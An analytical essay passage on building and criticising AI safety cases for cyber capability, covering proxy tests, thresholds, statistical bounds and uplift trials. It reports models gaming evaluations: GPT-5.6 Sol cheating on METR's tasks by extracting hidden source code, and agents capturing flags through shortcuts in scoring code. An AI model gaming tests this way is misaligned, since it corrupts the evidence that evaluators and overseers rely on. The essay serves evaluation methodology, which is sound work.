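Someone whose job is to show that the system is safe can easily overlook all these gaps. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) reserved the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe, and her central criticism is that such an argument is one-sided. As Touzet and colleagues restate it, people writing safety cases look for evidence of safety and unconsciously disregard the rest. A logically compelling case can then hide failure scenarios that nobody has examined. Leveson concluded that assurance cases would work better if the people writing them tried to show that the system is unsafe.

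In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety" that had replaced actual safety.

The usual rule that a system is unsafe until its developer proves otherwise does not answer Leveson's objection, because it governs how the reviewer reads a case, and the author may still start by presuming the system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this presumption among the common faults of current practice, and adds that writing the case after development has finished increases the pressure to show that the system is safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the charge that engineers only produce them at the end, but accept that confirmation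 bias is a credible risk. The cyber template is more exposed to this bias than most, since it supports a decision to deploy a model that already exists and that the developer presumably wants to sell.

Defenders reply that a good case has to include the arguments against itself. *Assurance 2.0* requires a documented search for defeaters, much as it expects engineers to keep a log of hazards. Barrett and colleagues explain that until somebody refutes a defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt, the claim it attacks is unsupported, and so is every claim above it. Applied strictly to the cyber template, this rule means that the unresolved defeaters D2.1 and D2.2 leave C2.2 unsupported, and therefore C1.1 and the objective as well. This isn't a flaw in the template, since a full case is expected to deal with the defeaters, but a developer who copied the diagram and filled in only the test scores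 would have established nothing about overall cyber risk.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the people who write the case often choose the defeaters too. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of superficial and "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look as if it has survived criticism. It recommends that authors record why they included or dismissed each defeater, the assumptions behind it and its potential impact, so that a reviewer can check the dismissals. A missing risk model is especially hard to catch because the diagram contains no claim about it to attack. It can only be raised as an objection to C3.x, by someone who has already thought of it.

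Risk modelling that starts from the harm is a better way to find it. Touzet and colleagues want developers to do this separately and use the results as evidence in the safety case. One of the methods they recommend is the fault tree, in which analysts start from an undesired event and work backwards through its causes. For an attack that cuts off a town's water, a very small tree might read:

water cut off = (phished password OR exploited flaw) AND (ability to operate the control software) AND (no detection in time).

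The analyst then lists the smallest combinations of causes that would produce the event. There are two here, one through the password and one through the flaw, and both require the ability to operate the control software. The template's two task suites cover finding and exploiting flaws, and phishing would come under another risk model. Neither suite tests whether the system can teach a data analyst to run a pumping station. This gap is much easier to notice when drawing the tree than when working down from "the system is safe".

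The case may still be sound despite the omission, because when harm requires several abilities at once, it may be enough to show that the system cannot supply one of them. But the developer would have to make that argument and show that the attacker cannot get the missing ability elsewhere. Fault trees do not support C2.2, because analysts can only include the methods they know.

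## Letting test tasks stand for a real capability

Once a developer has chosen its risk models, it has to test whether the system enables them. In the cyber template, argument step A3 replaces claim C3.1, which is about the technical non-expert, with claims about two suites of capture-the-flag challenges. C4.1 covers finding vulnerabilities and C4.2 covers exploiting them, each with its own tasks and threshold. Below this step the argument is about test scores, and only side-claim C4.x, that the tasks and thresholds are adequate, connects those scores to attacks.

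### Which way the inference has to run

Write R for "the system can do the real thing" and P for "the system passes the test". An inability argument goes from a failed test to a missing capability, so it needs

not P → not R, which is the same as R → P.

R → P means that anything able to do the real task would pass the test. Someone arguing that a system is dangerous needs the converse, P → R, and a test can support one of these inferences without supporting the other. For example, anyone fit to drive can read a number plate at 20 metres, so failing a driver's eyesight test is strong evidence of unfitness, but passing it is almost no evidence of how well someone drives.

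Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the high-level capability. Correlation is not enough to support an inability claim, because it doesn't show whether the test's errors are capable systems failing or incapable systems passing. Suppose 100 systems take a test and half of them have the capability. All 50 incapable systems fail, and so do 15 of the capable ones. The correlation between passing and being capable is a strong 0.73, and every system that passes is capable. But 15 of the 65 systems that failed are capable too, so anyone who inferred inability from failure would be wrong 23% of the time.

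The condition that Goemans and colleagues put on C4.x has the implication in the right direction, since failure to beat the threshold "in either task suite" must imply that the risk model is of no concern. But "either" could mean one suite or both. Failing one suite is enough only if the attacker can't get the missing skill elsewhere, and attackers often exploit flaws that somebody else has found and published. Requiring failure on both suites is therefore safer.

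If a test is harder than the real task in a relevant way, a system can fail the test and still be able to do the real task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem with Cooling Tower, one of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the range in April 2026, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the network. As AISI pointed out, the failure was therefore little evidence of whether the model could attack industrial equipment. A real attacker might have had help with the IT part. Testers can avoid this problem by starting some runs halfway through the range.

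A test can also be too hard because it offers only one target. A model fails a capture-the-flag challenge if it can't break into the one system it is given, whereas a criminal can move on to another company. Suppose a model can break into 2% of small companies' networks. It would score about 2% on a representative suite and look harmless, but an attacker who used it on 100 companies would have an 87% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. A low average score is therefore much better evidence against harm to a named target than against harm to the weakest of many targets.

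A test that is easier than the real task does not have this problem. AISI's earlier ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, and AISI notes that they lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A model that fails even under those conditions is unlikely to succeed against a defended network. However, an easy test can raise false alarms, because harmless models may pass it.

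Making a cyber range more realistic can weaken an inability argument. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes ranges in which AI agents defend the network while another agent attacks it. The defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario. If a model scores below the threshold only because a developer added such defenders, the inability claim covers only targets that are at least as well defended.

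### Choosing the tasks

Argument step A4 splits C4.x into C5.1, which covers the tasks, and C5.2, which covers the thresholds. The tasks are adequate if they are strong indicators of the system's ability to help a technical non-expert find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues suggest arguing either that the tasks are similar to steps the attack requires or that they predict success at those steps for some other reason.

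A developer who argues from similarity has to check that an attacker needs the step a task tests. The template's examples, from the public suite Cybench, include finding which file contains a vulnerability and which lines of code are responsible. Someone who attacks a water company from outside usually has no access to the source code. They might guess a password or use a published exploit, and a model that cannot read code well could still help with that. The argument from prediction requires data on how test scores have matched real performance. Goemans and colleagues list experiments and expert opinion as the evidence (E5.1 and E5.2). They also mention prediction evaluations, which test how well somebody can forecast whether results will carry over to untested conditions.

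Defeater D5.1 is that testers may have an incentive to choose tasks that the system fails, for instance under commercial pressure to release it. This can distort the result even if every task is reasonable on its own. Suppose testers draft 100 tasks and the model solves 30. If they then drop 25 of the solved tasks as too easy, the same model's score falls from 30% to under 7%.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar kind of selection. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force recorded where returning aircraft had been hit to decide where to add armour. Although the fuselage had more holes per square foot than the engines, Abraham Wald recommended armouring the places with the fewest holes. The records covered only aircraft that had survived, and those hit in these places had not come back.

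Testing people on the final suite doesn't solve the selection problem, because the testers removed tasks that the *model* found easy. People may have found those tasks hard, in which case removing them raises human scores and makes the model look even weaker by comparison. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the task selection or following an external task standard. A simpler safeguard is to finalize the task list before anyone runs the model on it.

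### Setting the threshold from human scores

C5.2 is the claim that the threshold separates levels of performance that matter in the real world. In the testable claim given earlier, the threshold was the apprentices' average score of 30%.

The average is a bad threshold because R → P requires apprentices to pass if they can do the real thing. Roughly half of them score below their own average, so the test would wrongly class about half of a capable group as incapable. A threshold that nearly all capable people beat, such as the score that 95% of them exceed, fits the argument much better. In a group whose scores vary a lot, that threshold could be 12% when the average is 30%.

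Volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. If apprentices make little effort when testers measure the baseline, the threshold will be too low, which errs on the side of caution. But if non-experts make little effort in a trial with the AI system's help, the trial will underestimate the uplift, which biases the decision towards release.

Good baselines are also rare. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of single challenges. For the rest, AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long each task would take, and it has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. AISI uses these figures to track progress, not to set safety thresholds, but a developer filling in C5.2 would face the same shortage.

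Defeater D5.2 concerns adding scores together. Goemans and colleagues note that skills interact, so a total within one suite or across several may not represent the full breadth of a system's real capability. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks, ten in each of four areas, and apprentices solve three in each area, averaging 30%. A model that solves all ten tasks on attacking websites and none of the others scores 25%, which is below a threshold set at the apprentices' average. Yet it is far more dangerous than an apprentice to a company whose weak point is its website. Setting a separate threshold for each area would show that the model exceeds the apprentices at attacking websites.

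Separate thresholds for each skill can miss a model that is dangerous only when it combines its skills. For example, a model that suspects a flaw can try to exploit it, and the result shows whether the suspicion was right. Testing flaw-finding and exploitation separately removes this feedback.

Claim C5.x, that tasks and thresholds are the only aspects that matter for adequacy, is an assumption in the template. It would be false if, for instance, a fault in the test environment made some challenges impossible to solve, because every system would then fail them, capable or not. A developer can easily check for this by having a person solve each task in the same environment.

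### Weighing a failure

Tests rarely satisfy R → P without exception, so the practical question is how much a failure should change a reviewer's mind. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a measure by I. J. Good, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which came out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Let C be the claim that the system lacks the capability and E the evidence that it failed the suite. Then

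Good(C, E) = log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ].

The measure is zero if failure is equally likely with and without the capability, and it grows as a capable system becomes less likely to fail. It equals the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence changes the odds on C, so a reviewer can multiply the prior odds by that factor to get the new odds.

The table applies the measure to three invented tests, using base-10 logarithms. The last two columns assume that the reviewer initially thought it 50% likely that the system has the capability.

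| Test | Chance of failing without the capability | Chance of failing with it | Ratio | Good's measure | Chance of capability after a failure | Chance of capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good proxy | 95% | 5% | 19 | 1.28 | 5% | 95% |
| Too hard | 99% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.15 | 41% | 97% |
| Too easy | 20% | 1% | 20 | 1.30 | 5% | 55% |

A failure on the easy test is as convincing as a failure on the good proxy, but 80% of harmless systems pass the easy test, and the reviewer learns little from a pass. Nearly all harmless systems fail the test that is too hard, but most dangerous ones do too, which makes a failure weak evidence of inability. Using the apprentices' average score as the threshold has a similar weakness. If a capable system has a 50% chance of scoring below it, a harmless system can be at most twice as likely to do so.

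The conclusion also depends on the reviewer's starting estimate. If the reviewer thinks it 80% likely that the system has the capability, perhaps because it is excellent at programming, failure on the good proxy lowers that estimate to 17%, while failure on the hard test lowers it only to 74%.

Testers can estimate the chance that a capable system fails the suite by giving it to people or AI systems already known to have the capability. If 20 people who find vulnerabilities for a living take the suite and 6 score below the threshold, the chance is about 30% for people like them. It may be different for AI systems, which find different things difficult than people do. Known-capable AI systems would make better test subjects, but there are few of them and they often resemble one another. These estimates also depend on testers having run the system being evaluated often enough to know that it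 truly scores below the threshold.

Because the measure is a logarithm, the values for independent tests add. It would take nine of the hard tests, all independent, to match one good proxy (9 × 0.15 = 1.35). Suites written by the same team usually aren't independent, because a system that fails one for lack of some tool will fail the others for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for additional evidence that would still be surprising if the claim were false. A human uplift study would probably add more evidence than a third capture-the-flag suite would.

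They also recommend applying the measure to the useful claim and not to the measured one. If it were applied to a measured claim such as "the model scored 12%", it would be very high for almost any well-run test, because a careful log is overwhelming evidence of the score even when the tasks have nothing to do with real attacks. They advise assessors to use such figures mainly to inform their judgement and not to make any particular number a rigid criterion. The chance that a capable system would fail the test is always partly a guess, but a developer who has to write down "30%" is less likely to overlook it than one who only writes "the tasks are adequate".

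### How well proxies have predicted real performance

Much recent criticism of AI benchmarks concerns scores that are too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in real settings. It cites a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed significant human effort before anyone could use it in a real project. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes some inflated scores to agents that get the right output without doing the task, for instance by reading the answers or exploiting the scoring code.

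*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced each run of agents built on six models to see how they obtained flags in capture-the-flag suites. The agents had reached the stage of exploiting a vulnerability in 89% of genuine flag recoveries, compared with 42% of those obtained by a shortcut. On Cybench, the agents recovered the flag in 36% of runs, and 62% of these recoveries were genuine, which suggests that they solved the challenge as intended in about 22% of runs.

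An inability argument can tolerate errors of this sort, because they make the system look more capable than it is. A developer could still misuse them by going through the logs, reclassifying every shortcut as a failure and reporting the lower score. An agent that took a shortcut never had to try the intended route, so the run doesn't show whether it could have succeeded that way. The testers should close the shortcut and run the task again.

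The more serious error occurs when a capable system fails the test, and AISI's results include a few likely examples. In its suite of single challenges, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to compare models over time. Under this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, but not the sixth. Once AISI lifted the limit, the model solved that task on every attempt too. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens wouldn't face this limit. AISI acknowledges that its limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do.

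AISI tests models on single challenges and on ranges, which simulate longer attacks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level single challenges. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

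High scores on single challenges didn't guarantee success on the ranges, since a real attack links dozens of steps that the challenges test separately. But every model that AISI reports finishing a range also did very well on the single challenges. This is evidence for R → P, which the inability argument needs, though it comes from only a handful of models and from ranges without defenders.

The single challenges are now too easy to be of much use for the strongest models. The later version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate how long a task a model can manage. A suite that every leading model passes can't support an inability claim about any of them. Developers then have to use harder tests to find something their models fail, and the harder the test, the more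 likely a dangerous model is to fail it too.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's newest range, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Sol's failure is evidence that it can't break into networks as well protected as this one. It is much weaker evidence that Sol can't break into the network of a small company with poor security, because a model could easily do that and still fail Zero Energy.

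Zero Energy is also easier than a real network in some ways and harder in others, so neither a pass nor a failure shows directly how a model would do against a real one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had no security team responding to intrusions, AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services directly. But the models began without any login details and had to recover a particular administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), whereas a real intruder might have bought a password or might only want to copy some files. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

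The range also tests the expert judgement that E5.1 and E5.2 rely on. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If experienced designers can misjudge the difficulty of their own range this badly, a developer should hesitate to base C5.1 on expert opinion about which tasks a capable model would pass.

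Some researchers want to narrow the gap by using more realistic tasks. *BountyBench* (2025) says the key limitation of capture-the-flag challenges is that they are not real-world tasks, and instead uses real software systems with real vulnerabilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends evaluations in open-ended environments to balance benchmarks. It points out that testers need large samples only to measure average performance, whereas a few hard attempts can reveal what a system can do at its best. That suits an inability argument well, because attackers need to succeed only once. But Balesni and colleagues regard some mismatch between tests and deployment as unavoidable and expect it to grow as AI systems take on more complex tasks.

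### Approximation that the diagram does not show

Critics can object that substitution makes an approximation look like a logical step. In a CAE diagram, the line from "scores below the threshold" up to "can't uplift a non-expert" looks the same as a line in a mathematical proof, and a reader can't tell whether the test is a close match or a rough one. The template makes this worse because its claims must be either true or false, so a proxy that misses 30% of dangerous systems has to count as either "adequate" or "inadequate". Touzet and colleagues add that performance on one benchmark probably reflects several capabilities at once. They treat capability scores as inputs to a model of risk, not as measures of risk.

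The usual reply is that the side-claim states the approximation, so a reviewer who doubts the proxy knows to attack C4.x. Bloomfield and Rushby also let a developer show any remaining doubt by labelling the step as inductive, attaching a defeater to it, or adding an unsupported claim that reads "something missing here". They prefer the last two because these mark where the doubt lies. If a developer uses any of the three, the whole case is labelled "inductive", so reviewers know to examine it with particular suspicion.

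Developers can also express the doubt as a number. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in the test results and 80% confident in C4.x. Multiplying the two gives 76% confidence in the parent claim, while adding the doubts (5% and 20%) leaves 75%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a further factor, f, for the strength of the step's justification. If f is 0.8, the 76% falls to about 61%. A poor match between tasks and reality already lowers confidence in C4.x, so lowering f for the same reason would count that doubt twice. Nobody has measured f for a cyber test suite, so the result looks more exact than it is.

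The reply shows that the notation can display the approximation, but the notation doesn't require it. "The proxy tasks and thresholds are adequate" is so vague that a reviewer would struggle to say what evidence would count against it. A better side-claim would be "no more than 5% of systems able to help a non-expert carry out this attack would score below the threshold". It states the size of the approximation in the diagram, and testers could refute it by finding capable systems that fail. Supporting it would require records of how systems that did well or badly in the laboratory later performed in real attacks. Touzet and colleagues list validated mappings of this kind, from laboratory tests to real-world risk, among the work still to be done.

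## From failed attempts to a bound on the success rate

Below the proxy tasks, the cyber template has one claim for each test set-up, such as a fully automated evaluation or a human uplift study (C6.1 to C6.n). Side-claim C6.x is that these set-ups suit the risk model, supported by expert input (E6.1). Step A6 then replaces each claim about what the system can do in a set-up with C7.1, which reports a result. In Goemans and colleagues' example, the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline".

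The run records support C7.1 by evidence incorporation, so they establish only that the model succeeded k times in n attempts under certain conditions and a certain scoring rule. C6.1 also covers attempts that nobody has run. To support it, a developer has to argue first that the success rate in this set-up is low, and then that no better method would raise it much. A6 combines both steps. Its side-claim C7.x covers the second, and evidence E7.1, such as an independent review, is meant to catch mistakes in running or interpreting the tests. No claim in the template addresses the possibility that the model succeeded so rarely by chance, so a developer who fills it in should add one, such as "the model's success rate in this set-up is below 3%".

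### The limit for a clean record

Let p be the model's chance of success on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten failures give a limit of about 26%, and 100 failures give about 3%. A common approximation for n failures, the "rule of three", is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed the problem for medical trials in 1983 and, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), stressed that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

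The 26% limit is the highest success rate that ten failures do not rule out at the 95% confidence level. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty such test campaigns would end without a success. It is not the probability that this model's success rate is below 26%, which also depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand.

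The same reasoning works when a model succeeds a few times, with the upper limit taken from the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for counts of successes. One success in ten attempts gives an upper limit of 39%, and three in ten give 61%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts on AISI's range The Last Ones, so its true success rate could be above 50%.

A developer can also pool the runs from a whole suite, but the pooled limit applies only to the average success rate. If a model fails 40 tasks ten times each, the 400 failures limit that average to about 0.75%. The model could still have a 26% chance of success on one task and none on the other 39, which matters if an attacker needs only the skill in that one task.

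### Retries

The ten-run test looks worse once users can try again. At a success rate of 26%, a user who makes ten attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of 95%. This follows from the way the limit is defined, since it is the rate at which ten attempts all fail only 5% of the time. More generally, if testers saw n failures and a user makes m attempts, the user's chance of at least one success could be as high as

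1 − 0.05^(m/n).

When m equals n this is always 95%, whether the number is ten or ten thousand.

| Failures in testing | Upper limit on the success rate | Highest chance of a success in a user's ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the numbers of runs needed to rule out success rates of 1% and 0.1%, which appear in the last two rows. To keep the user's chance of succeeding at least once below 5%, testers need about 58 times as many runs as the user will make attempts, or 585 runs for ten attempts. That is affordable for a short question but very expensive for a 20-hour cyber range, which AISI usually runs ten times.

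The number of attempts to allow for depends on the risk model. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can try as many times as they can afford, and can check each result by running it. Someone attacking a live network may alert the defenders with the first failure. Retries also help less when the user can't recognise a success. If one of a hundred sets of laboratory instructions is right, a novice may not know which one to follow.

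### What counts as one attempt

The formula needs a side-claim, such as "The attempts were independent, users will face the same conditions, and each attempt had enough tokens and time." Any of these three parts could be false.

Attempts are not independent if they share a cause of failure. If a misleading instruction in the prompt makes every run fail, ten runs contain no more information than one, and the limit for a single failure is 95%. Partial dependence is more common. Kaur applies a correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of runs by

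1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is here the number of runs in a group, such as runs on variants of one task, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A clean record of 250 runs then counts as about 74, and the limit rises from 1.2% to 4%. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

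What counts as one trial also matters when a person does the testing. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has made one attempt. The unit also matters in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but readers can calculate only a rate per prompt. Kaur wants developers to publish the exact k and n and to say what counted as one trial.

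Testers usually start each run afresh, but a user can learn from failed attempts, for example by pasting the error message from one attempt into the next. Clymer and colleagues raise this problem for AI systems that try to get around their safeguards, and suggest giving the system some failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate. The same precaution would suit an inability test.

A run that stops because it has used up its tokens is unfinished, and counting it as a failure can be badly wrong. However many extra runs AISI had done under its token limit, it would not have found that GPT-5.5 could solve the last of its six longest tasks.

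### Progress that survives a failure

Harmful tasks often have several stages, and full successes are too rare to measure, so testers sometimes start the model at the beginning of each stage. In a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed ten runs at all four stages of one such task. The testers reported a bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a complete trial succeeds.

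Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many attempts that record covers if the chance of completing the task must stay below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt here means one try at one stage. Forty failures are still compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every stage, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. What follows depends on what a failure costs:

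- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, with a probability of about 0.088⁴, or 0.006%, from any given starting point. The record then covers 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact calculation.
- If the agent keeps each stage it has passed, it needs any four successes. The record then covers only ten attempts.

In some real attacks, the attacker keeps earlier progress after a failed step, and in others they lose it. An intruder who has stolen a password normally keeps it after the next step fails, while one who sets off an alarm may have to start again. A developer who reports only a bound on the success rate of one complete trial leaves out this difference.

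Both figures depend on the assumption that an agent's chance of passing each stage is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't confirm this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list ways the assumption can fail, for instance if the agent improves between attempts or reaches a stage in a different state from the one the testers prepared. Both figures also depend on there being no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates built up from stages can be lower than the success rate on the whole task.

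### Forecasting successes too rare to see

A single run shows only whether the model succeeded or failed, and a model that failed may still have a small probability of succeeding on the same input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict rare events from small tests. For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated large sets of queries asking for instructions and measured each query's probability of producing a harmful answer. They then used extreme value theory to extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample to the highest probability in a much larger set.

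When the method forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, it underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous error for a safety case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows a similar plan and reports reliable forecasts for 70% of a set of 7,725 queries from measurements on the other 30%.

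Neither result covers users who try something new. The 7,725 queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. They also tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the sample size, well short of the billions of queries a popular model handles.

Jones and colleagues' misuse tests mostly concern models trained to refuse, so the forecasts are about how often the refusal fails. An inability case would need the same measurements on a version without safeguards. These measurements would also take a lot of compute for an agent that works for hours, because testers can read probabilities directly from the model only for one specified answer. For anything else, they have to run each task many times.

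### Errors in the count

The limit also depends on the number of successes, k, which depends on how testers score the runs. Broken tasks, refusals and cheating can make a model look less capable than it is.

A model that solves 12 of 40 tasks scores 30%. But if faults make ten of the tasks impossible, it solved 40% of the solvable ones, which would put it above a threshold of 35% instead of below it.

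A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Suppose a model has no successes in 100 runs, 15 of which were refusals. The upper limit on its success rate is 3.0% if the refusals count as failures and 3.5% if they are left out. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done no better on the refused tasks than on the rest. But models tend to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, which are the ones the developer most needs to know about. If all 15 would have been successes, the limit is about 22%. Testers can avoid this problem by running a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

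Cheating had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and Sol's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

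| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

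Counting cheating as failure is the least cautious choice in an inability argument because it gives the lowest score, though it is reasonable for comparing models on honest work. The highest figure isn't a sound upper bound either, because it lies far outside the range where METR trusts its suite. As with shortcuts in capture-the-flag tests, the remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR adds that the prompts and the exact task wording can also influence how much a model cheats, so testers may be able to reduce cheating by changing them.

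METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In the template's terms, C7.1 gave almost no support to this conclusion. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This warning is relevant to anyone citing such a report as the independent review in E7.1.

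### When a human trial finds no difference

In human uplift studies, the equivalent of a clean record is a result of "no significant difference". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical biology laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading language models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off.

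The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of 77 people in the language-model group did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is therefore compatible with models reducing a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A developer who wrote "a randomised trial found no uplift" would be claiming more than the trial can support.

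Other results from the trial suggest some uplift. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), though none of these differences was statistically significant. It was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the pooled data and estimated that help from language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate uses far more of the data than the main outcome does, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it counts progress on easier tasks as evidence about harder ones.

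The trial was a superiority trial, which assumes that the models make no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm, the reverse of the usual rule in a safety case. It also favors weak studies, because a study with fewer participants is less likely to find a significant difference.

An equivalence test reverses the assumption. The researchers state in advance the largest uplift they would accept, say a ratio of M, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies between 1/M and M. An inability argument needs only the interval's upper limit to be below M, because a model that makes novices less successful is not dangerous. Hong and colleagues' interval for the main outcome would pass for M = 3 and fail for M = 2. M has to come from the risk model, since whether doubling a tiny chance of success is acceptable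 depends on how many people try and how much harm one success does.

The cost of such a trial depends heavily on how often people succeed without help. Suppose the models make no difference and a fraction p of both groups succeeds. For a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of M, at the usual 5% error rate, each group needs roughly

2 × (1 − p)/p × (1.645 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

people. With p = 6%, ruling out a doubling takes about 560 people in each group, over seven times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and ruling out a ratio of 1.5 takes about 1,630. With p = 55%, close to the internet group's rate in cell culture, 85 people in each group would be enough to rule out a ratio of 1.5. Researchers can therefore save a great deal by measuring an easier step, but then the developer has to argue that uplift on the easier step is a good guide to uplift on the whole attack.

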